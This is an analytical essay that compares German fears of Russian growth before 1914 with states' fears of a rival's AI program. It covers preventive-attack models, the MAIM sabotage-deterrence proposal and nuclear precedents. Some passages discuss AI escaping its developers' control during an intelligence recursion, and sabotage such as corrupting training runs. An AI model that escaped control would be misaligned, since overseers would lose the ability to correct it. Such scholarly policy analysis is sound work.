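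To a rival, launchers leaving their garrisons could look like preparations to attack, as Russia's measures of late July 1914 did to the German generals. A government that has made its own missiles safe can stay calm about such movements, but this does not reassure its rival. The government would also have to convince the rival that its AI cannot find the rival's submarines, and the best proof would be to reveal what its sensors can detect.

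## Germany's fear of Russia's growth and the case for preventive war

In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's strength in a few years more than they feared the next few days. A government has the same kind of fear if it expects a rival's AI to expose its missiles within a few years. Germany's fear may explain why it gave Austria-Hungary the blank check in early July, which neither the railway timetables nor the belief in the offensive explains well.

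### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

Suppose state R is growing stronger and state D is falling behind. R wants peace while it grows, so it promises to treat D generously later. D has no reason to believe this promise, because once R is stronger it can threaten war to get a better deal, and no court will make it keep its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can arise even if neither state is aggressive or misinformed, and it can arise whether R's new strength comes from railways or from an AI program.

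Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when it leads to war. Two states share a territory worth 1 a year. A war would give one of them the whole territory for good but destroy a fraction d of its value. Δ (delta) is the amount by which R's chance of winning is about to rise. If both states care enough about the future, D prefers to fight now when

Δ(1 − d) > d

The left-hand side is what D would lose by fighting after the shift instead of before it. The right-hand side is what the two states together save by keeping the peace.

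For example, suppose R's chance of winning rises from 40 percent this year to 70 percent next year, and war destroys a fifth of the territory's value. If D fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year. After the shift, R could expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year from a war and would accept no less in a settlement, which leaves D at most 0.44. The left-hand side of the condition is 0.24 and the right-hand side is 0.20, so D attacks. A permanent split of 0.55 for D and 0.45 for R would be better for both than a war now, but R would not keep to it once it could expect 0.56 from a war.

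The speed of the shift matters as well as its size, because R can give D a larger share while R is still weak. The table shows what each choice is worth to D over time if D values next year's income at 95 percent of this year's.

| How R's chance of winning rises | Fighting now | Waiting, at most |
|---|---|---|
| From 40 to 60 percent in one year | 9.60 | 10.88 |
| From 40 to 70 percent in one year | 9.60 | 9.36 |
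| From 40 to 70 percent over two years, in equal steps | 9.60 | 9.89 |

D fights only in the middle case.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that this kind of theory does not explain how fighting solves the problem. In Powell's example the winner keeps the territory forever, but a real loser may recover. In March 1918 Germany forced Russia to give up Poland, the Baltic provinces and Ukraine, but lost control of them within a year, after its defeat in the west. A general who wanted to fight Russia before it grew too strong also needed some idea of how a victory would keep it weak.

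### Russia's army program and railways

Russia rebuilt its army after losing to Japan in 1905. Its "Great Program", which the tsar approved in the summer of 1914, was to enlarge the peacetime army by about two-fifths by 1917. French loans were paying for new railways toward the German border, which were due to be finished at about the same time. Russia also had three times Germany's population.

The railways threatened Germany's war plan in particular, because the plan would stop working once Russia could mobilize nearly as fast as Germany. German officers therefore expected a sudden loss of power around 1917. If they had planned to defend in the west, they might have expected a slower decline. In Powell's terms, their own plan made the shift in power larger and faster.

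Germany could have responded to Russia's growth by spending more on its armed forces instead of fighting. In the forum edited by Jervis and colleagues, Trachtenberg cites Niall Ferguson's finding that Germany spent only about 3.5 percent of its national income on its armed forces on the eve of the war. Ferguson thinks Germany could have afforded more, but that its political institutions prevented it.

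Stephen Schuker, another historian in the forum, objects that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. Robert Jervis finds their fears reasonable anyway. Powell's argument supports Jervis, because D can expect a stronger R to demand more even without evidence of hostile plans. Schuker's objection is more useful for judging the German leaders than for explaining what they did.

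### The meeting of December 1912

On 8 December 1912, during the First Balkan War, Kaiser Wilhelm met his military and naval chiefs. Bethmann Hollweg had said in parliament that Germany would fight if Russia attacked Austria-Hungary, and Britain had just responded with a sharp warning. Moltke said that war was unavoidable and the sooner it came the better. The navy was not ready, and the Kaiser reluctantly agreed to wait.

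Fritz Fischer, in *War of Illusions* (1969), treated this "War Council" as a decision to start a war within the next few years. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg was not there and heard about it only days later. Fischer wrote that the chancellor then went along with it and saw a need to prepare the nation psychologically for a great war.

Trachtenberg checked the document behind this claim, a memorandum that Bethmann Hollweg wrote on 14 December. In it the chancellor calls the armed forces' proposals "entirely unfeasible" at first glance and forbids any press campaign for them. Admiral Georg von Müller, whose diary is the main record of the meeting, wrote that the result was almost nothing. The military measures that followed were modest. Almost all historians have given up Fischer's reading. In 1988 Fischer denied ever saying that the war was planned at the meeting, though he plainly did say so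 in his book.

The meeting is still good evidence of what Moltke wanted, but it is poor evidence of a government plan, because within weeks Germany was restraining Austria-Hungary. In February 1913 Bethmann Hollweg warned Vienna that Russia could hardly stand by during an attack on Serbia. He called it a grave error to use force when there was some prospect of settling the conflict on better terms later. The political scientist Dale Copeland takes this to mean that Germany was waiting for a better moment to fight. But Bethmann Hollweg could also have been hoping that diplomacy would improve his position.

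### What Moltke and Bethmann Hollweg said about Russia

The best-known evidence for a preventive motive comes from private remarks that somebody else usually wrote down.

| Remark | Source | Reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Moltke to the Austrian chief of staff, Conrad, February 1913: a European war must come "sooner or later" | Moltke's own letter | He was telling Conrad to wait, so he had reason to sound warlike |
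| Moltke to Conrad, May 1914: Germany has no superiority over the French | Conrad's memoirs, published in the 1920s | Conrad was defending his own record after a defeat |
| Moltke to the foreign secretary, Jagow, spring 1914: Germany can still just about cope, but not in two or three years | Jagow's record of the talk | Jagow seems to have written it after the war, and it shows him resisting pressure for war |
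| Bethmann Hollweg to his secretary, Kurt Riezler, July 1914: the future belongs to Russia, which "grows and grows" | Riezler's diary, published in 1972 | The July entries are on loose sheets, and some historians suspect that Riezler rewrote them |
| Bethmann Hollweg to the politician Conrad Haussmann, February 1918: it was "in a certain sense" a preventive war | Haussmann's note | Bethmann Hollweg had lost office and was pointing to the army's advice |

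Moltke's wish for an early war is well established. No single source would settle the matter, but his letter of 1913 and the record of the December meeting agree with what Conrad and Jagow reported later. He did not expect an easy victory in 1914, but he thought Germany's chances would be worse afterward.

Bethmann Hollweg's motive is harder to establish. His 1918 remark is plain enough, and in 1919 he told the historian Friedrich Thimme that the army's view had affected how Germany handled Serbia. But the historians Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte, who know this evidence well, deny that he was thinking of a preventive war in July 1914.

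On 18 July Jagow wrote to the German ambassador in London that Russia was not ready to fight but would be in a few years. He concluded that Russia would want to avoid war, so Austria-Hungary could probably fight Serbia alone. Fischer nevertheless presented the letter as an argument for fighting Russia now. Worry about Russia's strength by 1917 could make a German official want either a European war or a small war in the Balkans before Russia was strong enough to stop it.

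### Fischer, Copeland and Clark

Fischer attributed the war to German ambition, arguing in *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961) and *War of Illusions* that Germany used the Sarajevo murders to start a war for the domination of Europe. He linked the July crisis to the drive for world power that Germany had begun in the 1890s and to the annexations its leaders planned after August 1914. He also argued that the ruling classes hoped a war would weaken the socialists at home.

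Few historians still accept the domestic part of Fischer's argument. In June 1914 Bethmann Hollweg said that a world war would greatly strengthen the Social Democrats and might topple some thrones. The French historian Raymond Poidevin, after long work in the German archives, found no document in which business leaders called for war. The evidence that Germany had ambitions abroad is stronger, but much of it dates from after the fighting began. A government that drew up plans for annexations in September may have wanted them in July, or may have thought of them only once it had armies in Belgium and France. Schuker replies that Trachtenberg greatly exaggerates Fischer's errors and that most of Fischer's readings hold up. Even so, Fischer explains what Germany hoped to gain from the war better than he explains why it risked one in July.

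Copeland drops the domestic argument and keeps the claim that Germany wanted the war. He thinks German leaders preferred a continental war to every other outcome, provided Austria-Hungary fought beside them. He contrasts this with the view he attributes to Trachtenberg, that Germany wanted a local war and only accepted the risk of a larger one.

| Germany's preference | According to Copeland | According to Trachtenberg, as Copeland describes him |
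|---|---|---|
| First | Continental war with Austria-Hungary's help | War between Austria-Hungary and Serbia only |
| Second | War between Austria-Hungary and Serbia only | A negotiated settlement |
| Third | A negotiated settlement | No change |
| Fourth | No change | Continental war with Austria-Hungary's help |
| Last | Continental war without Austria-Hungary | Continental war without Austria-Hungary |

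Copeland argues that Germany held Austria-Hungary back in 1912–13 but pushed it forward in 1914 because by then Germany had finished its own military preparations and had found a crisis in which Russia would take the blame. He also argues that Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, weeks before it expected to fight there, to stop Russia and Austria-Hungary from reaching a last-minute agreement. He cites Müller's diary as evidence. According to the diary, when the Kaiser thought on 1 August that France might stay neutral, Moltke complained that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well.

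That remark shows what Moltke wanted, but he was complaining to the Kaiser, who was overjoyed at the prospect of a smaller war. According to a record of the discussions on 5 July, the German leaders agreed that Russia would stay out if Austria-Hungary moved quickly. Copeland also has to treat the telegram of 30 July, in which Bethmann Hollweg told Vienna to negotiate, as a way of shifting the blame. Copeland makes a convincing case about Moltke but has not shown that the chancellor and the Kaiser preferred a continental war to every peaceful outcome. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that they accepted the risk of a continental war because they thought Germany would do worse in a later one.

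In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark spreads responsibility for the war among Europe's governments. He argues that Austria-Hungary had real grievances against Serbia, and that Russia and France had committed themselves to Serbia's defense in a way that threatened Austria-Hungary. He quotes the French leader Raymond Poincaré telling the Russian ambassador in October 1912 that he was "not afraid" of the idea of starting a war in some circumstances.

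Some of Clark's evidence is weaker than the rest. He takes at face value the story that in November 1912 the Russian war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, told the prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, that an early war would be profitable. But the story comes from memoirs that Kokovtsov published in 1935, and in July 1914 Sukhomlinov was privately letting Sazonov know how weak the army was.

Clark explains better than Fischer or Copeland why Vienna wanted to fight Serbia and why Russia would not let it. His account is weaker on why Germany encouraged in 1914 what it had prevented a year earlier, a change that Germany's fear of Russia helps explain. Williamson (2014) takes a sensible middle position in *July 1914 revisited and revised*, arguing that Germany remains central to any explanation but now shares that place with other powers.

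### Why several powers thought 1914 a good year to fight

Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, asks why all the great powers on the continent saw 1914 as a favorable moment for war. This is odd because military strength is relative. If waiting until 1917 would leave Germany worse off, it should have left France and Russia better off. According to SIWPS's *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*, Snyder answers that worries about allies and domestic politics shaped each power's calculations. Good Authority, a political science site, adds another factor, the mistaken belief that attacking was the best way to defend.

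France's position shows how worry about an ally could make an earlier war look better. Suppose the French think that, with Russia's help, they have a 60 percent chance of winning in 1914 and a 70 percent chance in 1917. A war that began over Serbia in 1914 was sure to bring in Russia, but a quarrel in 1917 might be over Morocco, and Russia might have only an even chance of joining in. If France alone would have a 20 percent chance, its overall chance in 1917 is 45 percent, so 1914 looks better even though the Franco-Russian alliance is growing stronger.

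Germany had a similar reason to prefer a Balkan quarrel. Bethmann Hollweg told Riezler that Germany could hope to win if it went to war for Austria-Hungary, rather than Austria-Hungary going to war for Germany. A Balkan dispute was therefore likely to bring both France and Germany the help of an ally that might not support them in another year.

General Edouard de Castelnau, the second-ranking officer in the French army, wrote on 30 July that France would never find a better strategic opportunity. Yet two days earlier he had told his son that the army would be in better shape in a year. Copeland replies that such remarks come mostly from late July, when the French already thought war inevitable and were choosing only between fighting with allies and fighting without them. He adds that France was lending Russia money for railways that would not be ready until 1917, which makes little sense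 for a government that wanted war sooner.

Copeland is right about the French government but not about all French generals, since Castelnau told the Russian military attaché in late 1912 that he would like a war. But generals had much less power in Paris than in Berlin. Poincaré did write that American mediation would be the worst thing that could happen to France, but that was on 6 August, after the war had begun. The puzzle therefore applies to soldiers in Berlin and Paris. It applies less to Russia, whose leaders had good reason to wait for their own program.

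### Why slowing the crisis would not have been enough

Moltke's reason for wanting a preventive war did not depend on who mobilized first. If Austria-Hungary had halted in Belgrade and the powers had negotiated, Russia would have felt safer and had less reason to hurry, but its railways would have kept expanding and Moltke would have been just as worried. A leader who thinks as he did sees a peaceful settlement as a loss and the next Balkan crisis as another chance to fight.

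However, this motive would have lasted only until Russia finished its program, because a German attack would then have had much less chance of success. To avert a preventive war, diplomats therefore needed to keep the peace for about three years, while in the last days of July an extra week might have been enough to calm the fear of moving second.

Powell's condition suggests what could have helped over those years. Germany could have spent more on its army or adopted a defensive plan, so that Russia's growth weakened its position less. Russia could have agreed to build its western railways more slowly. But Russia wanted those railways partly because it was the slowest to mobilize. Delaying them would have eased Germany's fear of 1917 but left Russia with more reason to mobilize early in every crisis before then.

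## Attacks meant to stop a rival's AI program

To stop Russia from growing stronger in 1914, Germany would have had to defeat the Russian army. A government that feared a rival's AI could attack smaller targets, such as the data centers where the rival trains its models or the factories that make its chips. A preventive attack might therefore look easier now than it did to Moltke. But the two countries with the strongest AI both have nuclear weapons, so an attack on either could bring nuclear retaliation, a risk Germany did not face in 1914.

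### When an attack might seem worth the risk

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) study what would tempt a government to attack a rival to stop its AI program. They treat this as a political question and ask what would follow if rapid progress toward AGI continued. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists the four variables in their framework. The table applies each variable to Germany in 1914 and to a country that fears a rival's AI.

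| Variable | Germany in 1914 | A country that fears a rival's AI |
|---|---|---|
| The shift in power that leaders expect | Russia's army and railways would be ready around 1917 | The rival might gain a little or a great deal, over months or decades |
| How well an attack would work | A victory would weaken Russia, but nobody knew for how long | Bombs could destroy data centers, but the rival could rebuild them |
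| What an attack would cost | A European war, which Moltke expected to be terrible | Anything from a diplomatic protest to a nuclear war |
| Whether leaders think a conflict is coming anyway | Moltke thought war must come "sooner or later" | Leaders might expect the rival to attack or bully them once it is stronger |

The speed and duration of the shift matter as well as its size. If companies and armies adopt AI slowly, a country that is behind has time to catch up. But if AI can improve itself and change the military balance within months, leaders may think they have only one chance to act.

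A successful attack can also achieve little. Bombing a data center destroys chips that may take months to replace, but the rival keeps its engineers and probably has copies of its models elsewhere. The attacker would need a way to use the time it gained. Hacking would cost less and carry less risk than bombing, but it would be less certain to work.

The last variable covers excessive demands as well as armed attack. A government that trusted a stronger rival to leave it alone would have no reason to launch a preventive attack. But such trust is hard because the rival, like Russia before 1914, cannot make a binding promise about what it will do later.

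Suppose a government rates the harm of losing its independence at 100 and the harm of a nuclear war at 200. It sees a 30 percent chance that its rival will use AGI to dominate it, and an attack would halve that chance. The attack would reduce the expected harm from domination by 15. If it also carried a 10 percent chance of nuclear war, it would add 20 in expected harm, so the government would hold back. If the government instead put the chance of domination at 60 percent, the same attack would reduce the expected harm from domination by 30, and the government would attack. A government might also attack at 30 percent if its rival had no nuclear weapons.

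Burdette and Demelash find the danger greatest if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first country to get it will keep its lead. After working through three scenarios, they judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but they think a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

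That ranking is plausible. A country that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, and might hope it would weaken any retaliation. A country that was behind would be attacking a stronger opponent based on a forecast. However, a country with a monopoly is also safer than its rival, so it has less to fear from waiting. Nobody has yet fought a war over AI, so the finding is a structured judgment, and another researcher could use the same four variables and rank the scenarios differently.

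### Using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in 2025 that the threat of such attacks could make war less likely. They called their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

The main trigger for such an attack would be what *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI does all the work of designing better AI. Today, AI helps human researchers do that work. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to be the most likely way for one country to leap far ahead of the others. They also think a country could plausibly lose control of its AI this way, which would threaten even its allies.

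A state that saw its rival approaching this point would start with spying and covert interference. Its hackers might corrupt a training run so that the new model performed badly. If the rival carried on, the state could openly attack the power supply to the rival's data centers, and eventually bomb the buildings. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney adds more extreme steps, including assassinating leading researchers and detonating nuclear weapons high above the United States to burn out its electronics. He thinks China would be much less likely to take these steps than to hack.

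Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be fairly easy now. The largest data centers give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company needs for the race.

Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM stabilizing because they expect states to consider sabotage anyway. Without agreed limits, a frightened government might wait too long and then start a war. Under MAIM, governments would discuss beforehand what they would not tolerate and escalate in steps, giving a rival several chances to stop. They would also avoid protecting their data centers in ways that looked like preparation for a breakout. Inspections could later replace much of the spying. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this arrangement would hold for some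 years, until states agree on something more reliable.

Most of the sabotage described as preemptive would be preventive, because a rival that automates its research is not about to attack anyone. The rival could remove the attacker's fear only by giving up a whole line of research.

### Whether the threat would work

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined country. They point out that a state loses its AI program whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack, so it may keep going and hope that the sabotage fails.

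How well the threat of sabotage deters a state depends on how much the state loses if its project fails. Suppose success is worth 100 to the state, stopping is worth zero, and sabotage loses it only the 10 spent on the project. Continuing is then worthwhile on average if the project has more than about a 9 percent chance of surviving, so saboteurs would have to succeed more than about 91 percent of the time to deter the state. If sabotage also did other damage that raised the loss to 100, they would need to succeed only half the time.

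Hendrycks and Khoja give a similar answer. They say that a state that pressed on would face increasingly severe interference and would have to spend heavily on protection. If it still refused to negotiate, its rivals would know that its intentions were hostile. This strengthens the threat by extending it beyond the AI project, so war would be more likely if deterrence failed.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, raised other objections in April 2025. They doubted that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when the two were only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small lead into a huge one. Wildeford and Delaney also doubted that governments had the foresight to take drastic action in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and military hackers already target foreign AI as part of their job. This is convincing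 for hacking but much less so for bombing, which a head of government would have to approve.

They also objected that nuclear deterrence depends on knowing who attacked, while a government may never find out who sabotaged its computers. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not need this, since a state that expects sabotage has reason to hold back no matter who would carry it out. But they also want each act of sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far. A training run that fails for no obvious reason cannot do that, because engineers may blame their own code or the government may blame the wrong country.

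It is also unclear what would count as going too far. A laboratory can hand over its research to AI one task at a time, and a country can add computing power gradually, so there may never be a day when a rival has to decide whether to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be before the United States used nuclear weapons, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. That comparison is weak because everyone would recognize a nationwide blackout as a hostile act, whereas a company would want to automate its research for profit even if its country had no rivals.

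Recent evidence makes the problem look harder. METR had unusual access to Anthropic but could still estimate the company's pace only roughly, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know less. If the AI Futures Project's latest forecast is right, governments may also have little time to agree on a threshold.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, feared that a recursion might last only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. If Abecassis is right, a government that relied on sabotage would have to act well before the recursion began, when it had even less evidence that one was coming.

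Rehman and colleagues also worry that a government might attack too early because it misjudged its rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but say that it comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They are right that governments would misread each other anyway, but a government that had promised to act once its rival reached a certain point would find it harder to ignore a doubtful report that the rival had reached that point.

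Delaney went through the debate again in December 2025 and put numbers on the argument, with China as the country that is behind.

| Step in the argument | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70 percent |
| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60 percent |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60 percent |

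Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works roughly as its supporters describe. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to back down. That is a considerable risk for a policy meant to prevent war, although Delaney does not say that this outcome would always lead to war, and the sabotage might be no more than hacking. The estimates are one researcher's guesses, and lowering the chance that China attempts serious sabotage to 30 percent would halve both results.

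The critics have proposed less threatening policies. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr proposes restraint, mutual assurance and resilience as an alternative to MAIM. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasize resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. MAIM depends on data centers staying vulnerable, but Burdette and Demelash would spread them out and harden them so that attacks take more effort and achieve less.

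### Why racing could invite an attack

In the AI race models by Tan and others, countries can speed up or slow down, but they cannot attack. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing should also expect an attack. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their survival first. A Chinese government that reasoned this way would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence, and might risk a limited attack on American data centers in the hope that Washington would not respond with nuclear weapons.

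They see three ways in which the United States might race without running this risk. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have less reason to hurry. The United States might hide its project, but a project this large would show in its electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements. Or China might refrain from attacking because it thought it could still win, but that requires a race so close that either side would risk losing if it slowed down for safety.

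The last of these is closest to the situation in late 2026. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so Beijing can reasonably hope to catch up without force. Russia has no such hope, and Delaney suggests that it might have more reason than China to attack, as do Hendrycks and Khoja. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States faces a dilemma over security, because its lead will not last if spies can steal its work, but its rivals may turn to force if they cannot.

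Their argument holds only for people who are confident in both assumptions. A government might think a decisive advantage is likely enough to justify spending money on AI but not likely enough to justify a nuclear risk. In the earlier example, a leader who put the chance of domination at 30 percent would not attack, but could still have good reason to race. They also cite simulation games in which countries that were losing the race regularly went to war. In those games, AI was radically transformative by definition, so the players did not have to wonder whether it would matter.

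Katzke and Futerman use an example to show how much a government's decision to build superintelligence depends on trust. In it, the United States thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10 percent chance of escaping control. If it does not build one, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would do better to wait if inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent, or if building brought a further 15 percent risk of an equally disastrous war.

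*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a less hopeful game between the United States and China. Cooperation would give both countries the most economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. Root then adds new weapons that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the contest more unstable.

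Repeated play usually helps players cooperate, because a country that cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. Here it surprisingly makes cooperation harder, probably because the country that reaches AGI first may be too strong to punish.

The two games differ mainly in what a country gains by acting alone. Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint a value of 10 to each country, and racing against a restrained rival a value of only 2, because the winner might lose control of its AI, provoke a war or end up under a dictatorship. In Root's first game, a country gains more by acting against a cooperative rival than by cooperating. When Root adds accumulating risks such as misuse and loss of control, cooperation could become possible, which brings the two results closer together. So the dispute is partly about how dangerous each government thinks its own AI is.

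### What past attacks on nuclear programs suggest

Governments have faced a similar choice when a rival was trying to build nuclear weapons.

| Years | Government and target | What the government did | Target's nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–64 | United States, China | Considered attacking nuclear sites and decided against it | None until October 1964 |
| 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Asked how Washington would react to an attack, but did not attack | A small number |
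| 1981 | Israel, Iraq | Bombed the Osirak reactor | None |
| 1994 | United States, North Korea | Prepared to bomb the Yongbyon site, then negotiated | Possibly material for one or two |
| 2007 | Israel, Syria | Bombed a reactor in the east of the country | None |
| 2025 | Israel and the United States, Iran | Bombed enrichment plants and other sites | None |

No government in these cases bombed the program of a country that already had nuclear weapons. Conventional forces could also deter an attack. In 1994, for example, North Korean artillery could have killed a great many people in Seoul. The record supports Burdette and Demelash's view that war between the United States and China over AI is unlikely.

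The history of nuclear weapons also gives some support to the point about monopolies. Most analysts believe that Israel is the only country in the Middle East with nuclear weapons, and it has attacked three countries that it thought might end its monopoly. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had the bomb, even though it knew that Soviet scientists were working on one. A country with a monopoly may therefore be able to attack but not want to.

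Iran is the best test of MAIM, because Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The campaign against Iran escalated through much the same steps as MAIM proposes. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged about a thousand centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists over the following decade. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and American aircraft joined in nine days later. Israel and the United States were at war with Iran again in 2026.

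The sabotage delayed Iran but did not persuade it to stop. Iran replaced the centrifuges, and it had already built its Fordow plant inside a mountain. In April 2021, two days after an explosion damaged its plant at Natanz, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, close to the level needed for a bomb. The longest pause came from the 2015 nuclear agreement, under which Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. Supporters of MAIM could say that the threat of force helped bring about the agreement. But Iran was far weaker than its attackers and had no nuclear weapons, so sabotage ought to work less well against the United States or China.

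After the Osirak raid, Saddam Hussein put more money and scientists into a secret weapons program. A country that lost its main data centers might likewise put its AI work under military control and protect it better. But AI may be easier to delay than a bomb. A state needs only a small amount of enriched uranium for a weapon and can hide the equipment, whereas the strongest AI now needs enormous numbers of chips and a lot of electricity.

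In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks show that data centers are now military targets. They are poor evidence that a government would start a war to destroy one, because the war had already begun and Iran was not trying to stop anyone from reaching AGI.

China would also find it hard to bomb data centers in the continental United States without nuclear weapons. Its main intercontinental missiles are built to carry nuclear warheads, and American officers who saw one coming could not be sure whether its warhead was nuclear. Hacking or hiring saboteurs would be easier and less likely to cause a nuclear war.

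### What Washington and Beijing seem to believe

The case for expecting an attack depends on leaders believing that a rival's AI will soon leave them helpless. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even AGI would be unlikely to give one great power a decisive victory over another, and that preventive conflict should be unlikely if policymakers agree. RAND's exercises provide some evidence of how the opposite belief affects people. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted the American government to respond more aggressively and were willing to bypass its normal procedures. Bypassing those procedures might exclude some of the officials who would object.

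American politicians often talk as though they believed this. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The American analyst Jacob Stokes has gone further, writing that Washington should consider military strikes on Chinese data centers if China is close to AGI. He added that officials would have to weigh the risk of escalation.

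The American government's actions suggest less alarm. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. He probably would not have done that if he expected Chinese AI to decide the balance of power within a few years. His slogan is better evidence that he wants American companies to win than that he would go to war if they lost.

There is even less sign of such a belief in Beijing. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. In 2025 the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips because it wanted them to use Chinese chips. A government that feared domination by American AI would probably have wanted them to buy every chip they could. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Chinese analysts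 must be as alert to the danger as American ones, but this is an assumption. China's leaders may have fears they do not express.

Leaders' attitudes could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over something that looks harmless. But they think leaders might take much greater risks if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. As a precedent, they cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to remove Soviet missiles.

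The Cuban Missile Crisis supports them only in part. President Kennedy had photographs of the missile sites, and an AI that is improving itself would leave no evidence as clear. He chose a naval blockade over the air strike that several of his advisers wanted, and he secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. He was willing to risk nuclear war to stop a shift in power, but he looked for a way to stop it without attacking.

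### Taiwan's chip factories

If fear of a rival's AI helped cause a war, that war might be over Taiwan. TSMC's factories there make most of the advanced chips that American AI depends on. China has claimed the island since long before AI was a concern, and it has not ruled out taking it by force. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

Niall Ferguson suggested that Xi might seize TSMC to cut short the American lead. TSMC's factories would be of limited use to him at first, because they rely on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and foreign software. But closing them might be enough, because American companies would lose most of their supply of new chips, while Chinese companies, which American export controls already restrict, would lose less.

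However, closing the factories would not affect the chips already running in American data centers. Suppose the United States has five times as much computing power as China. With Taiwan's chips it doubles that amount every year, and without them it adds only 20 percent. China adds 50 percent a year from its own factories in either case. After two years, the United States would still be ahead, by about nine to one if trade had continued and by about three to one if China had started a major war to close the factories.

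This reason for attacking also gets weaker over time. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, and American companies install more Taiwanese chips every month. If Beijing did want to stop American AI in this way, it would do better to act early, much as Moltke wanted to fight before Russia finished its railways. But an invasion would take months of visible preparation and might bring in the American navy, so chips alone are a poor reason to risk one.

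Attacks on a rival's AI program could matter more in a crisis that began for other reasons, such as a Taiwanese declaration of independence or a collision at sea. Washington would be less willing to give way if it thought its lead in AI was at stake, and Beijing might be less willing to wait for a better opportunity. If fighting broke out, each side could attack the other's data centers without having to start a war. Delaney notes that such attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish once the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

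## Features of AI deployment that raise or lower the risk of war

A country with a strong AI program can do a good deal to raise or lower the risk of being attacked. It decides where to build its data centers, how much to tell others about its models, and whether to connect AI to its nuclear forces. But some of the steps that protect a country also frighten its rivals.

### Five features that matter

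When a country hides its AI program, its rivals have to guess how advanced it is, and a government that fears for its survival will tend to guess high. Publishing test results can correct exaggerated fears, but it won't reassure a rival whose fears are justified. Moltke knew a good deal about Russia's army program, and what he knew alarmed him. Openness therefore calms rivals when no country is close to a breakthrough, but may alarm them when the leader is about to pull away.

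Short and long leads each reduce some risks and increase others. If the lead is short, the country behind can expect to catch up without using force, but laboratories are tempted to spend less time on safety. A long lead lets the leader be careful, but the country behind may conclude that it is running out of time. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, the arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that nobody can be sure how large a lead is or how long it will last, which should make governments slower to take risks based on it.

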